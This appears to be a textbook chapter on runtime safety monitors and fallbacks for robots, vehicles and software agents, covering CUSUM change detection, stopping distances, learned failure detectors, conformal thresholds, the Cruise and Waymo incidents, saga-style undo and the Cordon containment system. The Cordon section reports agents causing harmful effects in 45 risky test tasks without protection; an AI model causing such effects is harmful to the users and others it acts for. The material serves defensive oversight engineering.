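Suppose the scanner measured 8 metres, its error is at most 0.6 metres, and the reading is 0.3 seconds old. If the cart drives at 1.5 metres per second and the worker walks towards it at 1.6, the true distance may be only 6.5 metres.

The monitor should test its condition using this lower limit instead of the raw reading. A lack of new scans then becomes a reason to stop, much like an expired lease. If no new scan arrives after a reading of 14 metres, the limit takes 1.1 seconds to fall below the ten metres the cart needs to stop.

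### A change hidden in the noise

When a worker steps into an empty aisle, the scanner's readings change by several metres, so one or two scans are enough to detect the worker. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose a film of oil on the floor makes the cart's wheels slip. The cart can compare its wheel speed with the speed it calculates from successive scans. On a dry floor, the difference between the two varies randomly around a known average. Oil raises that average by one standard deviation, the typical size of the random variation. No single reading looks unusual, but the cart now needs much more room to stop.

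CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method for finding such changes that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance:

1. Subtract the normal average from the new reading and divide by the standard deviation. The result is $z_t$.
2. Subtract an allowance $k$ and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.
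4. If the total is above a threshold $h$, raise an alarm.

In one formula, the total is:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The allowance is usually half the shift the monitor is meant to detect, so $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation. Each reading then lowers the total by 0.5 on average before the shift and raises it by 0.5 on average afterwards. An occasional high reading before the shift therefore has an effect on the total that soon disappears. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart with this allowance detects the chosen shift sooner than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

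*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring factory processes, works through 15 simulated readings. Their average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading on. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, part of the calculation looks like this:

| Reading | $z_t$ | Total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
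| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The fourth reading is the highest, but this is due to noise, and the total soon falls back. The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. A limit of three standard deviations on each reading would never have raised the alarm, because none of the 15 readings is that far from the average.

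The total is less useful for finding when the change began. It was last at zero at the first reading, and dating the change from there would place it six readings too early. The cart's alarm therefore can't show exactly where the oil starts.

### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

With these settings, the textbook chapter gives an average delay of 10.38 readings in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Its chart checks for both increases and decreases and raises a false alarm every 465 readings on average. A monitor that checks only for increases raises false alarms half as often, about once every 930 readings.

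The cart takes ten readings a second, so a false alarm every 930 readings would make it brake for no reason every 93 seconds, or about 310 times in an eight-hour shift. The same rate per reading would make false alarms rare in a factory that measures one part an hour.

The designer can raise the threshold, and an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows what this costs. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it because it is simple. If the average has shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations, the average number of readings before an alarm is:

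$$N \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

With an allowance of 0.5, this gives two short formulas:

- With no shift ($\delta = 0$), false alarms are about $2(e^b - b - 1)$ readings apart.
- With a shift of one standard deviation ($\delta = 1$), the delay is about $2(b - 1)$ readings.

Each increase of 1 in the threshold therefore makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but adds only two readings to the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives bounds with the same pattern, in which the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. For the cart, the results are:

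| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 1.6 m |
| 8 | 32 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 m |
| 10.7 | 8 hours | 2.2 seconds | 3.3 m |

Making false alarms about 300 times rarer costs the cart only 1.7 metres. This is a good bargain if those 1.7 metres are available.

The delay also depends on the size of the shift. With a threshold of 5, CUSUM takes 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the cart drives 5.7 metres in that time. It takes 2.6 readings to detect a shift of three standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.0 that a plain limit on single readings needs. Since each method is faster for some changes, factories often run both at once. The cart should too, using a plain limit to catch a sudden skid and CUSUM to catch a slight loss of grip.

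A fault may remain after an alarm and a restart. For this case, the textbook chapter describes a "head start", which begins the total at half the threshold instead of zero. If the shift is present from the start, the head start reduces the average delay from 10.4 to 6.35 readings. False alarms on the two-sided chart become only slightly more frequent, going from one in 465 readings to one in 430.

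### Readings that share an error

All these figures assume that the random errors in different readings are independent, but on a real floor they often aren't. A bump may disturb ten readings in a row, and CUSUM adds them up as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the speed estimate updates five times a second, but the monitor reads it ten times a second and so counts every value twice. This is equivalent to halving the threshold from 5 to 2.5. By Siegmund's approximation, false alarms then come about every 14 seconds (69 fresh values) instead of every 93 seconds.

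iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, which outlines the international standard on CUSUM charts, lists dependence between successive readings as a special situation. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) works out thresholds for such readings by numerical calculation. A warehouse can also record the cart during normal driving, count the alarms and adjust the threshold. This takes patience when the target is one false alarm in eight hours, because even ten false alarms would take about 80 hours of driving to collect.

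The formulas also assume that the designer knows the normal average and standard deviation. If new tyres slightly change the usual difference between the two speeds, the monitor may keep reporting oil on a dry floor.

### How far the cart travels before it stops

After the alarm, the cart still has to stop. Its controller takes a time $t$ to react, during which the cart continues at speed $v$ and covers a distance $vt$. It then brakes with a steady deceleration $a$. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds, and the average speed during that time is $v/2$, so the braking distance is $v^2/(2a)$. The stopping distance is the sum:

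$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The cart is moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.75 metres before it starts braking and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.9 metres to stop. Stopping takes two seconds, as in the earlier example of a lease on an aisle.

The distance the cart covers before the alarm comes on top of this:

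$$d_{\text{total}} = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Detecting the worker in the aisle takes two scans, or 0.2 seconds, which adds 0.3 metres and brings the total stopping distance to about 2.2 metres. CUSUM's delay in detecting the oil adds 3.3 metres. The oil also weakens braking. If the deceleration falls to 0.4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows from 1.1 to 2.8 metres, and the cart travels nearly 7 metres from the first slip to a standstill.

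The same equation gives a speed limit for places where the cart can't see far. If the view ends after a distance $d$ and detection and reaction together take $T$ seconds, the highest speed from which the cart can stop in time is:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2T^2 + 2ad} - aT$$

With $T = 0.7$ seconds on a dry floor, the cart can approach a corner with 2 metres of visible floor at 1.4 metres per second. With 1 metre of visible floor, it has to slow to about 0.9. The cart can therefore keep moving when its view is obstructed, provided the harness treats the hidden area as possibly occupied and reduces the speed.

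### Keeping enough distance from a walking person

A fixed obstacle waits where it is, but a worker may walk towards the cart while it brakes. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, includes this movement in its *protective separation distance*. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took over the material on shared workspaces. The distance has six terms:

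$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The example figures for the cart assume 0.7 seconds for detection and reaction and 1.5 seconds for braking:

| Term | What it covers | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped | $1.6 \times 2.2$ = 3.5 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | $1.5 \times 0.7$ = 1.05 m |
| $S_s$ | the braking distance | 1.1 m |
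| $C$ | how far a part of the body, such as an arm, can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 1.0 m |
| $Z_d$ | the error in the person's measured position | 0.6 m |
| $Z_r$ | the error in the robot's own position | 0.1 m |
| $S_p$ | total | 7.4 m |

The standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second if the system doesn't measure the person's actual speed. Nearly half of the required distance comes from the person's walking, so the cart's 2.2-metre path from detection to standstill is much shorter than the distance it needs. The worker eight metres ahead is only 0.6 metres outside the required distance.

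Halving the cart's speed reduces the required distance from 7.4 to 4.8 metres, because the cart covers less ground before it stops and the worker has less time to walk.

On the oily floor, braking takes 3.75 seconds instead of 1.5, and the required distance grows to 12.7 metres. The cart's monitor checks for only ten metres of clear path, so the check could pass on every scan while the cart was driving too fast to stop safely. To keep the requirement at 7.4 metres, the cart would have to slow to about 0.8 metres per second. The distance in a safety condition is valid only while the assumption about the brakes holds, so the cart needs the grip monitor to detect when it fails.

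ISO 10218 mainly covers robot arms and the machines around them. Driverless carts have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which a real cart would have to meet. The calculation here only shows which quantities matter, and the formula doesn't cover a worker who runs or one the sensor never detects.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

For many tasks, nobody can write the condition as a distance, so a monitor has to recognise that an attempt is going wrong without a formula for failure. A robot arm that folds cloth or stacks plates usually runs a learned policy (a neural network), and such policies still fail often. The best average success rate that *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites for RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, is 22.48%.

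*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and his colleagues built from two separate checks. The consistency check looks for erratic movements by comparing consecutive action chunks, which are the short sequences of movements the policy plans. These chunks overlap in time because the policy replans before the robot has finished a chunk. In a familiar situation, the overlapping plans should roughly agree.

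However, a policy may choose at random between two good routes, so comparing two single plans would be misleading. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old batch and the new one, using only the moments that both cover. It then adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_i D(\text{plans}_i,\ \text{plans}_{i+1})$$

Sentinel raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ passes a threshold. Unlike the total in CUSUM, the sum $\eta_t$ never falls, so it grows during successful runs too. The threshold has to be high enough for a whole successful run to finish without raising an alarm.

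The consistency check can't detect a failure in which the robot's actions are consistent but wrong, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. The progress check therefore uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. That would be far too slow to prevent an imminent collision, but it is usually fast enough for a robot that has stalled.

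In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency check alone detected 44% of failures. Adding the progress check raised detection to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Where failures were erratic, adding the progress check made the monitor worse overall. In a box-closing task, for example, the consistency check alone detected 99% of failures with a 6% false alarm rate. Adding the progress check raised detection to 100% but the false alarm rate to 13%.

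Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair. Sentinel detected all 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. These results are good, but the sample is small enough that a monitor that detects 75% of failures would still detect all 10 about 6% of the time. The first alarm came on average 9.6 seconds after the start of a run, but this doesn't show how long before the failure it came. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

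### Learning from failed runs

Sentinel needs only successful runs to set up its consistency check. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, also learns from failed ones. It trains a small classifier on the policy's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it turns an image into a movement. The labels usually show only whether the whole run succeeded, and SAFE applies that label to every moment of the run. In a failed run, it therefore also treats the good movements before the mistake as signs of failure.

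Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to use the same labels to find when the mistake happened. They train a detector so that the highest failure score in a failed run exceeds the highest in a successful run. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise must also exceed the average before it. The detector takes about a millisecond per step and was more accurate than a vision-language model that took 2.3 seconds per step on the same runs.

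*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of a movement before the robot makes it. One part of the monitor assesses the current camera image. Another predicts a compressed description of the scene after the policy's proposed movements and assesses that. Either part can raise the alarm. To test whether the prediction used the proposed movements, Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, fell from 76% to 67%. Random guessing scores 50%.

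The following table compares results on real robots. "New" tasks are ones that the detector had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | pushing a chair | 95% |
| SAFE, tested by Park and colleagues | cubes: familiar / new | 99% / 80% |
| | kitchen: familiar / new | 78% / 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek | cubes: familiar / new | 97% / 91% |
| | kitchen: familiar / new | 97% / 97% |
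| SAFE, tested by Liu and colleagues | cloth / plates / cubes | 69% / 89% / 68% |
| ReAP | cloth / plates / cubes | 71% / 90% / 80% |

The SAFE figures come from the developers of competing monitors and are for the better known of its two versions, a simple network that judges each moment separately. The tests also use different robots, tasks and thresholds, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that monitor is better. Hide-and-Seek has the strongest results on new tasks, which matter most for a robot whose surroundings change.

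These scores are less impressive once needless stops are taken into account. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, and Liu and colleagues used limits from 5% to 25%. In the robot tests of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the harm from stopping more than about 3% of successful attempts outweighed the benefit of detecting every failure. Where a failure only wastes time, it may therefore be better to use monitors like these to trigger a second check than to stop the robot.

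How early an alarm comes is hard to judge from the published figures. In simulation, ReAP's first alarm came on average 40% of the way through a failed run, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Diff-DAgger, another method in the same comparison, raised alarms after only 16% of the run on one set of tasks, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. As with ProbGuard, early alarms mean little if the monitor also raises them in successful runs. A designer needs to know how many seconds remain after an alarm before the robot drops or hits something, and whether the robot can stop in that time.

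In the tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms but let the robot continue, which allowed them to compare several monitors on exactly the same runs. As a result, the tests also don't show whether acting on the alarms would have prevented any failures.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

These monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from runs that went well:

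1. Record $M$ successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these $M$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the largest acceptable share $\alpha$ of successful runs with a false alarm.
4. Use the score at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 runs and a 5% limit, the position is $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

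The method works because, if the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the second-highest recorded score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. The scores don't need to follow a normal distribution or any other known distribution. Successive readings don't need to be independent either, because each run contributes a single score.

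With only 10 recorded runs, even a threshold set at the highest score guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%. Guaranteeing at most 5% takes at least 19 runs. Agia had 10 runs for the chair and 50 for each simulated task.

Park and colleagues use a version whose threshold changes during the run. Scores naturally rise at difficult moments, such as when the gripper closes, so a single threshold high enough for those moments could miss trouble at easier ones.

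The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect a failure. The limit also applies to each run, so a robot that completes 400 tasks a day with a limit of 5% may still stop unnecessarily 20 times a day.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every possible ordering of the new run and the recorded ones is equally likely. If the warehouse installs brighter lamps or the robot starts handling heavier boxes, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the stated limit is no longer guaranteed.

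In the box-closing task, Agia compared Sentinel with other monitors, including one that raised the alarm when the scene looked unlike the recorded runs. Under the original conditions, that monitor stopped 2% of successful runs. When the researchers changed the size of the boxes, it stopped every successful run, even though the policy still closed 41% of the boxes. Sentinel's consistency check, calibrated on the same runs, had a false alarm rate of 6% before the change and 7% after it. The guarantee doesn't cover that result either, but it suggests that changing the size of a box affects the steadiness of a policy's plans less than it affects the look of the scene.

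A runtime monitor for changing environments therefore relies on a threshold that is valid only while the environment stays the same. The warehouse can check whether the threshold is still valid by having people review a sample of alarms and using CUSUM again to track the share that were false. But once an alarm stops a run, nobody can be sure whether the run would have succeeded. It is easier to collect new successful runs after every known change, such as a software update or a new product, and recalculate the threshold.

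### Several sensors with the same weakness

A better threshold can't make up for a blind sensor, so robots near people usually have more than one. The benefit depends on how the robot combines them. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of the people in the aisle and raises a false alarm in 1% of the scans of an empty one. If all errors are independent, the results are:

| The cart stops if a person is reported by | Missed people | False alarms |
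|---|---|---|
| a single sensor | 1% | 1% |
| either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

For a possible collision with a person, the "either of two" rule is usually right, because a needless stop does much less harm than a collision. Sentinel and ReAP combine their two checks this way too, so in some tests Sentinel detected more failures than either check alone but also raised more false alarms.

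This table's assumption that sensors miss people independently is optimistic. Two laser scanners of the same model have trouble with the same black clothing and the same glass door, and steam blinds both at once. They may also share a power supply, a clock or a software error. In a simple model from reliability engineering, a fixed share of each sensor's misses has a common cause. If that share is 10%, both sensors miss 0.1% of people for common reasons and another 0.008% by coincidence. The total of about 0.11% is eleven times the figure in the table. Adding a third scanner of the same kind would barely reduce this total.

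Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. A camera works poorly in the dark, where a laser scanner works normally, and an ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass that a laser passes through. A bumper that cuts the power on contact depends on none of these sensors, but it acts only after the cart has touched someone.

The cart also has to recognise a sensor that has failed without reporting an error. Real readings always vary a little, so if a moving cart receives exactly the same scan twice, its scanner has probably frozen. A small marker on the cart's frame, at a fixed distance from the scanner, should appear in every scan. If the marker disappears, the lens may be dirty, and the monitor should report "unknown" instead of "clear". If the camera detects a person where the scanner detects empty floor, the cart should slow down at once, before working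 out which sensor is right.

A monitor can share a weakness with the policy it checks. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek read the policy's internal activity, so if that activity doesn't reflect a hand beside the plate, these monitors have little to detect it from. ReAP processes the images with a separate network, so it can avoid some of the policy's mistakes, but a smear on the shared camera affects both. For a robot near people, the protective stop should therefore use its own sensor and a fixed distance rule, even if a learned monitor also checks the task.

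## Stopping safely, undoing work and resuming

When the cart brakes for a worker, it still has a load to deliver and perhaps another cart waiting behind it. An interrupt can lead to four kinds of response:

- **Pausing** keeps the task and its records so that the agent can continue later. The travel agent pauses while the manager looks at a new fare.
- **Cancelling** ends the task, though the agent may still have to undo some of its work, such as a hotel reservation for a trip that is off.
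- A **fallback** replaces the agent's normal behaviour with a simpler one. A cart with a dirty scanner can creep to the nearest parking bay.
- A **handover** gives a decision, or the controls, to a person.

A handover takes time, and the person may not answer. The agent therefore needs a pause or a fallback to cover the wait.

### When halting causes harm

A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing further harm. For the cart, standing still is usually a safe state. A drone with four rotors falls if its motors stop, and it can hover only until its battery runs down. If it has 12 minutes of power left, needs 5 to fly home and land, and keeps 2 in reserve, it can wait at most 5 minutes for its operator to respond before it has to fly home.

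Stopping can be the wrong response in software too. Suppose an agent is converting the prices in a travel company's database from euros to cents, one batch at a time. If it is interrupted halfway through, some 412-euro flights will be listed as 412 and others as 41200 in the same column. A program that expects euros will then offer some of these flights for 41,200 euros, and one that expects cents will offer others for 4.12 euros. Finishing or reversing the conversion would be safer than leaving it half done.

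A better plan adds a second column for cents, fills it while every program still reads the old one, and switches the programs over at the end. An interrupt during the copying leaves a half-filled column that no program reads. If the whole change fits into one database transaction, the database undoes the unfinished part. The designer should work out in advance where each task can stop, because an interrupted agent has little time to do so.

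### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described a general design for fallbacks in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which does the normal work and may be too complicated to verify, with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can check thoroughly. A decision module chooses between them in every control cycle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had new control software for normal use and a backup based on the older 747.

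The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. Let $R$ be the set of states from which it can. The complex controller may act for the next interval $\Delta$ only if every state the system could reach in that time is still in $R$:

$$\text{Reach}(x,\Delta) \subseteq R$$

When the cart approaches a fixed obstacle, the simple controller just brakes. The cart needs about 1.9 metres to stop and could travel another 0.15 metres before the next decision, a tenth of a second later. The module therefore has to switch to the simple controller when less than 2.05 metres of floor are free. If it waits until only 1.5 metres are free, the cart can't stop before hitting the obstacle.

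The guarantee depends on an accurate reading of the current state and a correct $R$, not on how well the complex controller works, so that controller can be a language model or a learned policy. Oil on the floor makes $R$ smaller, and a module that still uses the $R$ for a dry floor will switch too late. Designers can leave a margin for this, but then the cart brakes more often than it needs to.

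Simplex is harder to apply to the travel agent. A script that blocks new orders is simple enough, but nobody has an equation for the states in which blocking orders is sufficient. If the agent has bought a ticket but not booked a hotel, blocking orders may leave the employee without a room.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

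| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the machine cuts power to its motors immediately | the cart's spring brakes close when the power goes |
| 1 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | the cart slows smoothly so that its boxes stay in place |
| 2 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | a robot arm holds a crate still and waits |

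Category 0 depends least on working software, but the machine can't control how it stops, so an arm without a brake may drop its load. Category 1 needs a working drive, so designers often add a time limit after which the power goes off anyway. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 suits a pause, but a drive fault could restart the arm, so when people are nearby, a separate safety function has to check that the arm stays still.

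The standard also requires that resetting an emergency stop doesn't restart the machine. Someone has to give a separate start command.

### Cruise: a fallback based on a wrong reading

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state at the end of a fallback, which reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over, but a level 4 vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The best place to stop depends on the situation, because a parking space is usually better than a traffic lane but getting there means driving further.

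On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, and that the car's software responded by moving the car out of traffic. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software didn't classify or track them as a person.

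The car had already detected the collision, so a faster alarm would not have helped. The mistake was the fallback, pulling over. A fallback should depend as little as possible on the perception that may just have failed. Pulling over safely requires knowing where the kerb is, what is around the car and whether anything is underneath it, while standing still requires much less. Another vehicle may hit the stopped car, but after an unexplained impact, standing still is the better choice until someone knows what the car has hit.

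In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that they would stay in place after a similar collision. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo: one blackout, many requests for help

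On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Cars from the robotaxi company Waymo treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles cross in turn, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that some had to wait. Fortune (2025) describes some cars stopping before junctions and others stopping in the middle of them.

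SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, but someone had to retrieve it in up to 64 cases. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it apparently on hold. The agency warns that its records probably miss many incidents and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

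Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If the cars normally send 5 requests a minute, they hardly wait. If a blackout raises this to 25, the queue grows by 5 requests a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach a person. A real queue would grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request, but it would still leave cars standing in junctions.

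In a blackout, all the cars need help for the same reason, but a company that plans its staff for an average day assumes that they need help independently. More staff also wouldn't have helped a car that couldn't contact them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile networks too. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

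Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new rides but didn't clear the streets. Firefighters often did that. SFMTA says they first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's intercom. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release the controls to the firefighters. At a later hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to clear its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

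Waymo has since changed how its cars handle outages. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars at unlit signals don't each need to ask the same question. A fleet-wide instruction will help less in an earthquake, when each car may face a different obstacle. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and to test them in exercises with the city. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for backup remote staff in catastrophic failures.

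A car that stops in a good place may not be able to stay there. In July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic ran out of battery while idling and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Like the hovering drone, an idling car needs a rule for leaving while it still has enough power.

Office agents can cause the same kind of backlog. If an airline changes its baggage rules, 300 travel-booking agents may each send the same manager an approval request. A harness that groups identical requests can get one answer and apply it to all of them.

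### An interrupted booking

Suppose the travel agent has bought the flight to Lisbon for 412 euros and reserved the hotel. It has just ordered the car when the client emails to move the meeting to the following week. The harness blocks further orders and pauses the agent.

After each step, the harness has saved a copy of the agent's notes, plan and working files, called a checkpoint. Restoring an earlier checkpoint is called rollback. Rollback can undo changes to a draft itinerary, but it doesn't affect the airline's records. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before the purchase, the agent no longer has any record of the ticket and may buy another. The list of orders therefore has to be stored where rollback doesn't change it.

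The orders themselves need compensating actions, which offset earlier actions without erasing them. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced a systematic way to use these in *Sagas* (1987). Each step $T_i$ in a sequence has a compensating action $C_i$. If the sequence has to end after step $j$, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

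For the trip, the harness might find the following:

| Order | State at the interrupt | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | ticket issued | move it to the new date | a 60-euro fee and any difference in fare |
| Hotel | room reserved | cancel, free until 18:00 on 10 May | nothing, if the agent cancels in time |
| Car | order sent, no reply yet | find out whether the order exists, then cancel it | possibly a charge |

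Undoing steps in reverse order is a sensible default because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. But if free cancellation of the hotel ends in ten minutes, the harness should cancel the hotel first, without waiting for the car company.

The agent should also avoid undoing its work too quickly. If the client hasn't settled on a new date, the meeting may move back to 12 May, and by then someone else may have taken the room. If waiting does no harm, the agent can ask the client before it cancels anything.

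A compensating action can also fail. If the hotel's server doesn't respond, the harness can retry safely with an idempotency key. If the retries still haven't worked after a set time, the harness should give the problem to the employee, with a list of what it has cancelled and what is still open.

Some effects have no compensating action that restores the original situation:

- The client has read an email. A correction only adds another email.
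- An outsider has seen a password. Its owner can replace it, but can't take back what the outsider has already done with it.
- Someone else has bought a seat that the agent gave up.
- The agent has deleted data that nobody backed up.
- A robot has injured someone.

For these actions, any check has to come beforehand.

### Cordon: holding effects back

An agent needs fewer compensating actions if it delays its effects until it has finished its work. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that does this with semantic transactions. A semantic transaction covers everything an agent does for one task, including its file changes, outgoing messages and permissions. It works as follows:

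1. Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy. The agent can see them, but other programs can't.
2. Messages, orders and other external actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which earlier results each step used. If the agent summarises a log that contains a password, the summary keeps its link to the log.
4. At the end, Cordon checks all the changes and waiting actions together.
5. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

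In the paper's notation, a transaction $T$ may commit, or take effect, only under this condition:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here $E$ is the set of external actions, which must still be waiting to run. $W$ and $D$ are the writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. $C_t$ contains the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at $t$, the time of the commit, so a permission that the user withdrew during the task no longer counts.

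Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around dangers that become visible only across several steps, the kind Cordon looks for. They also adapted the existing defences for the test instead of running the original products.

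The results for rollback are more relevant to interrupts. The researchers ran five failed tasks three times each, undid the failed step and checked whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with commands from Git, the program that many developers use to track changes to files:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover differences | Could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
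| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed them, but one task still failed because Git hadn't restored the files' access permissions. The sample was small, with only five prepared failures, but it shows that a folder can look restored when it isn't.

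Cordon added little time of its own. When a person approved every risky task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. When the person rejected them all, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended sooner. On ordinary customer-service and programming tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

If the system crashes, Cordon uses its log to determine how to recover. It can abort a task that hasn't run any commands. If a command was still running, a person has to review it, because the log doesn't show how far the command got. Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

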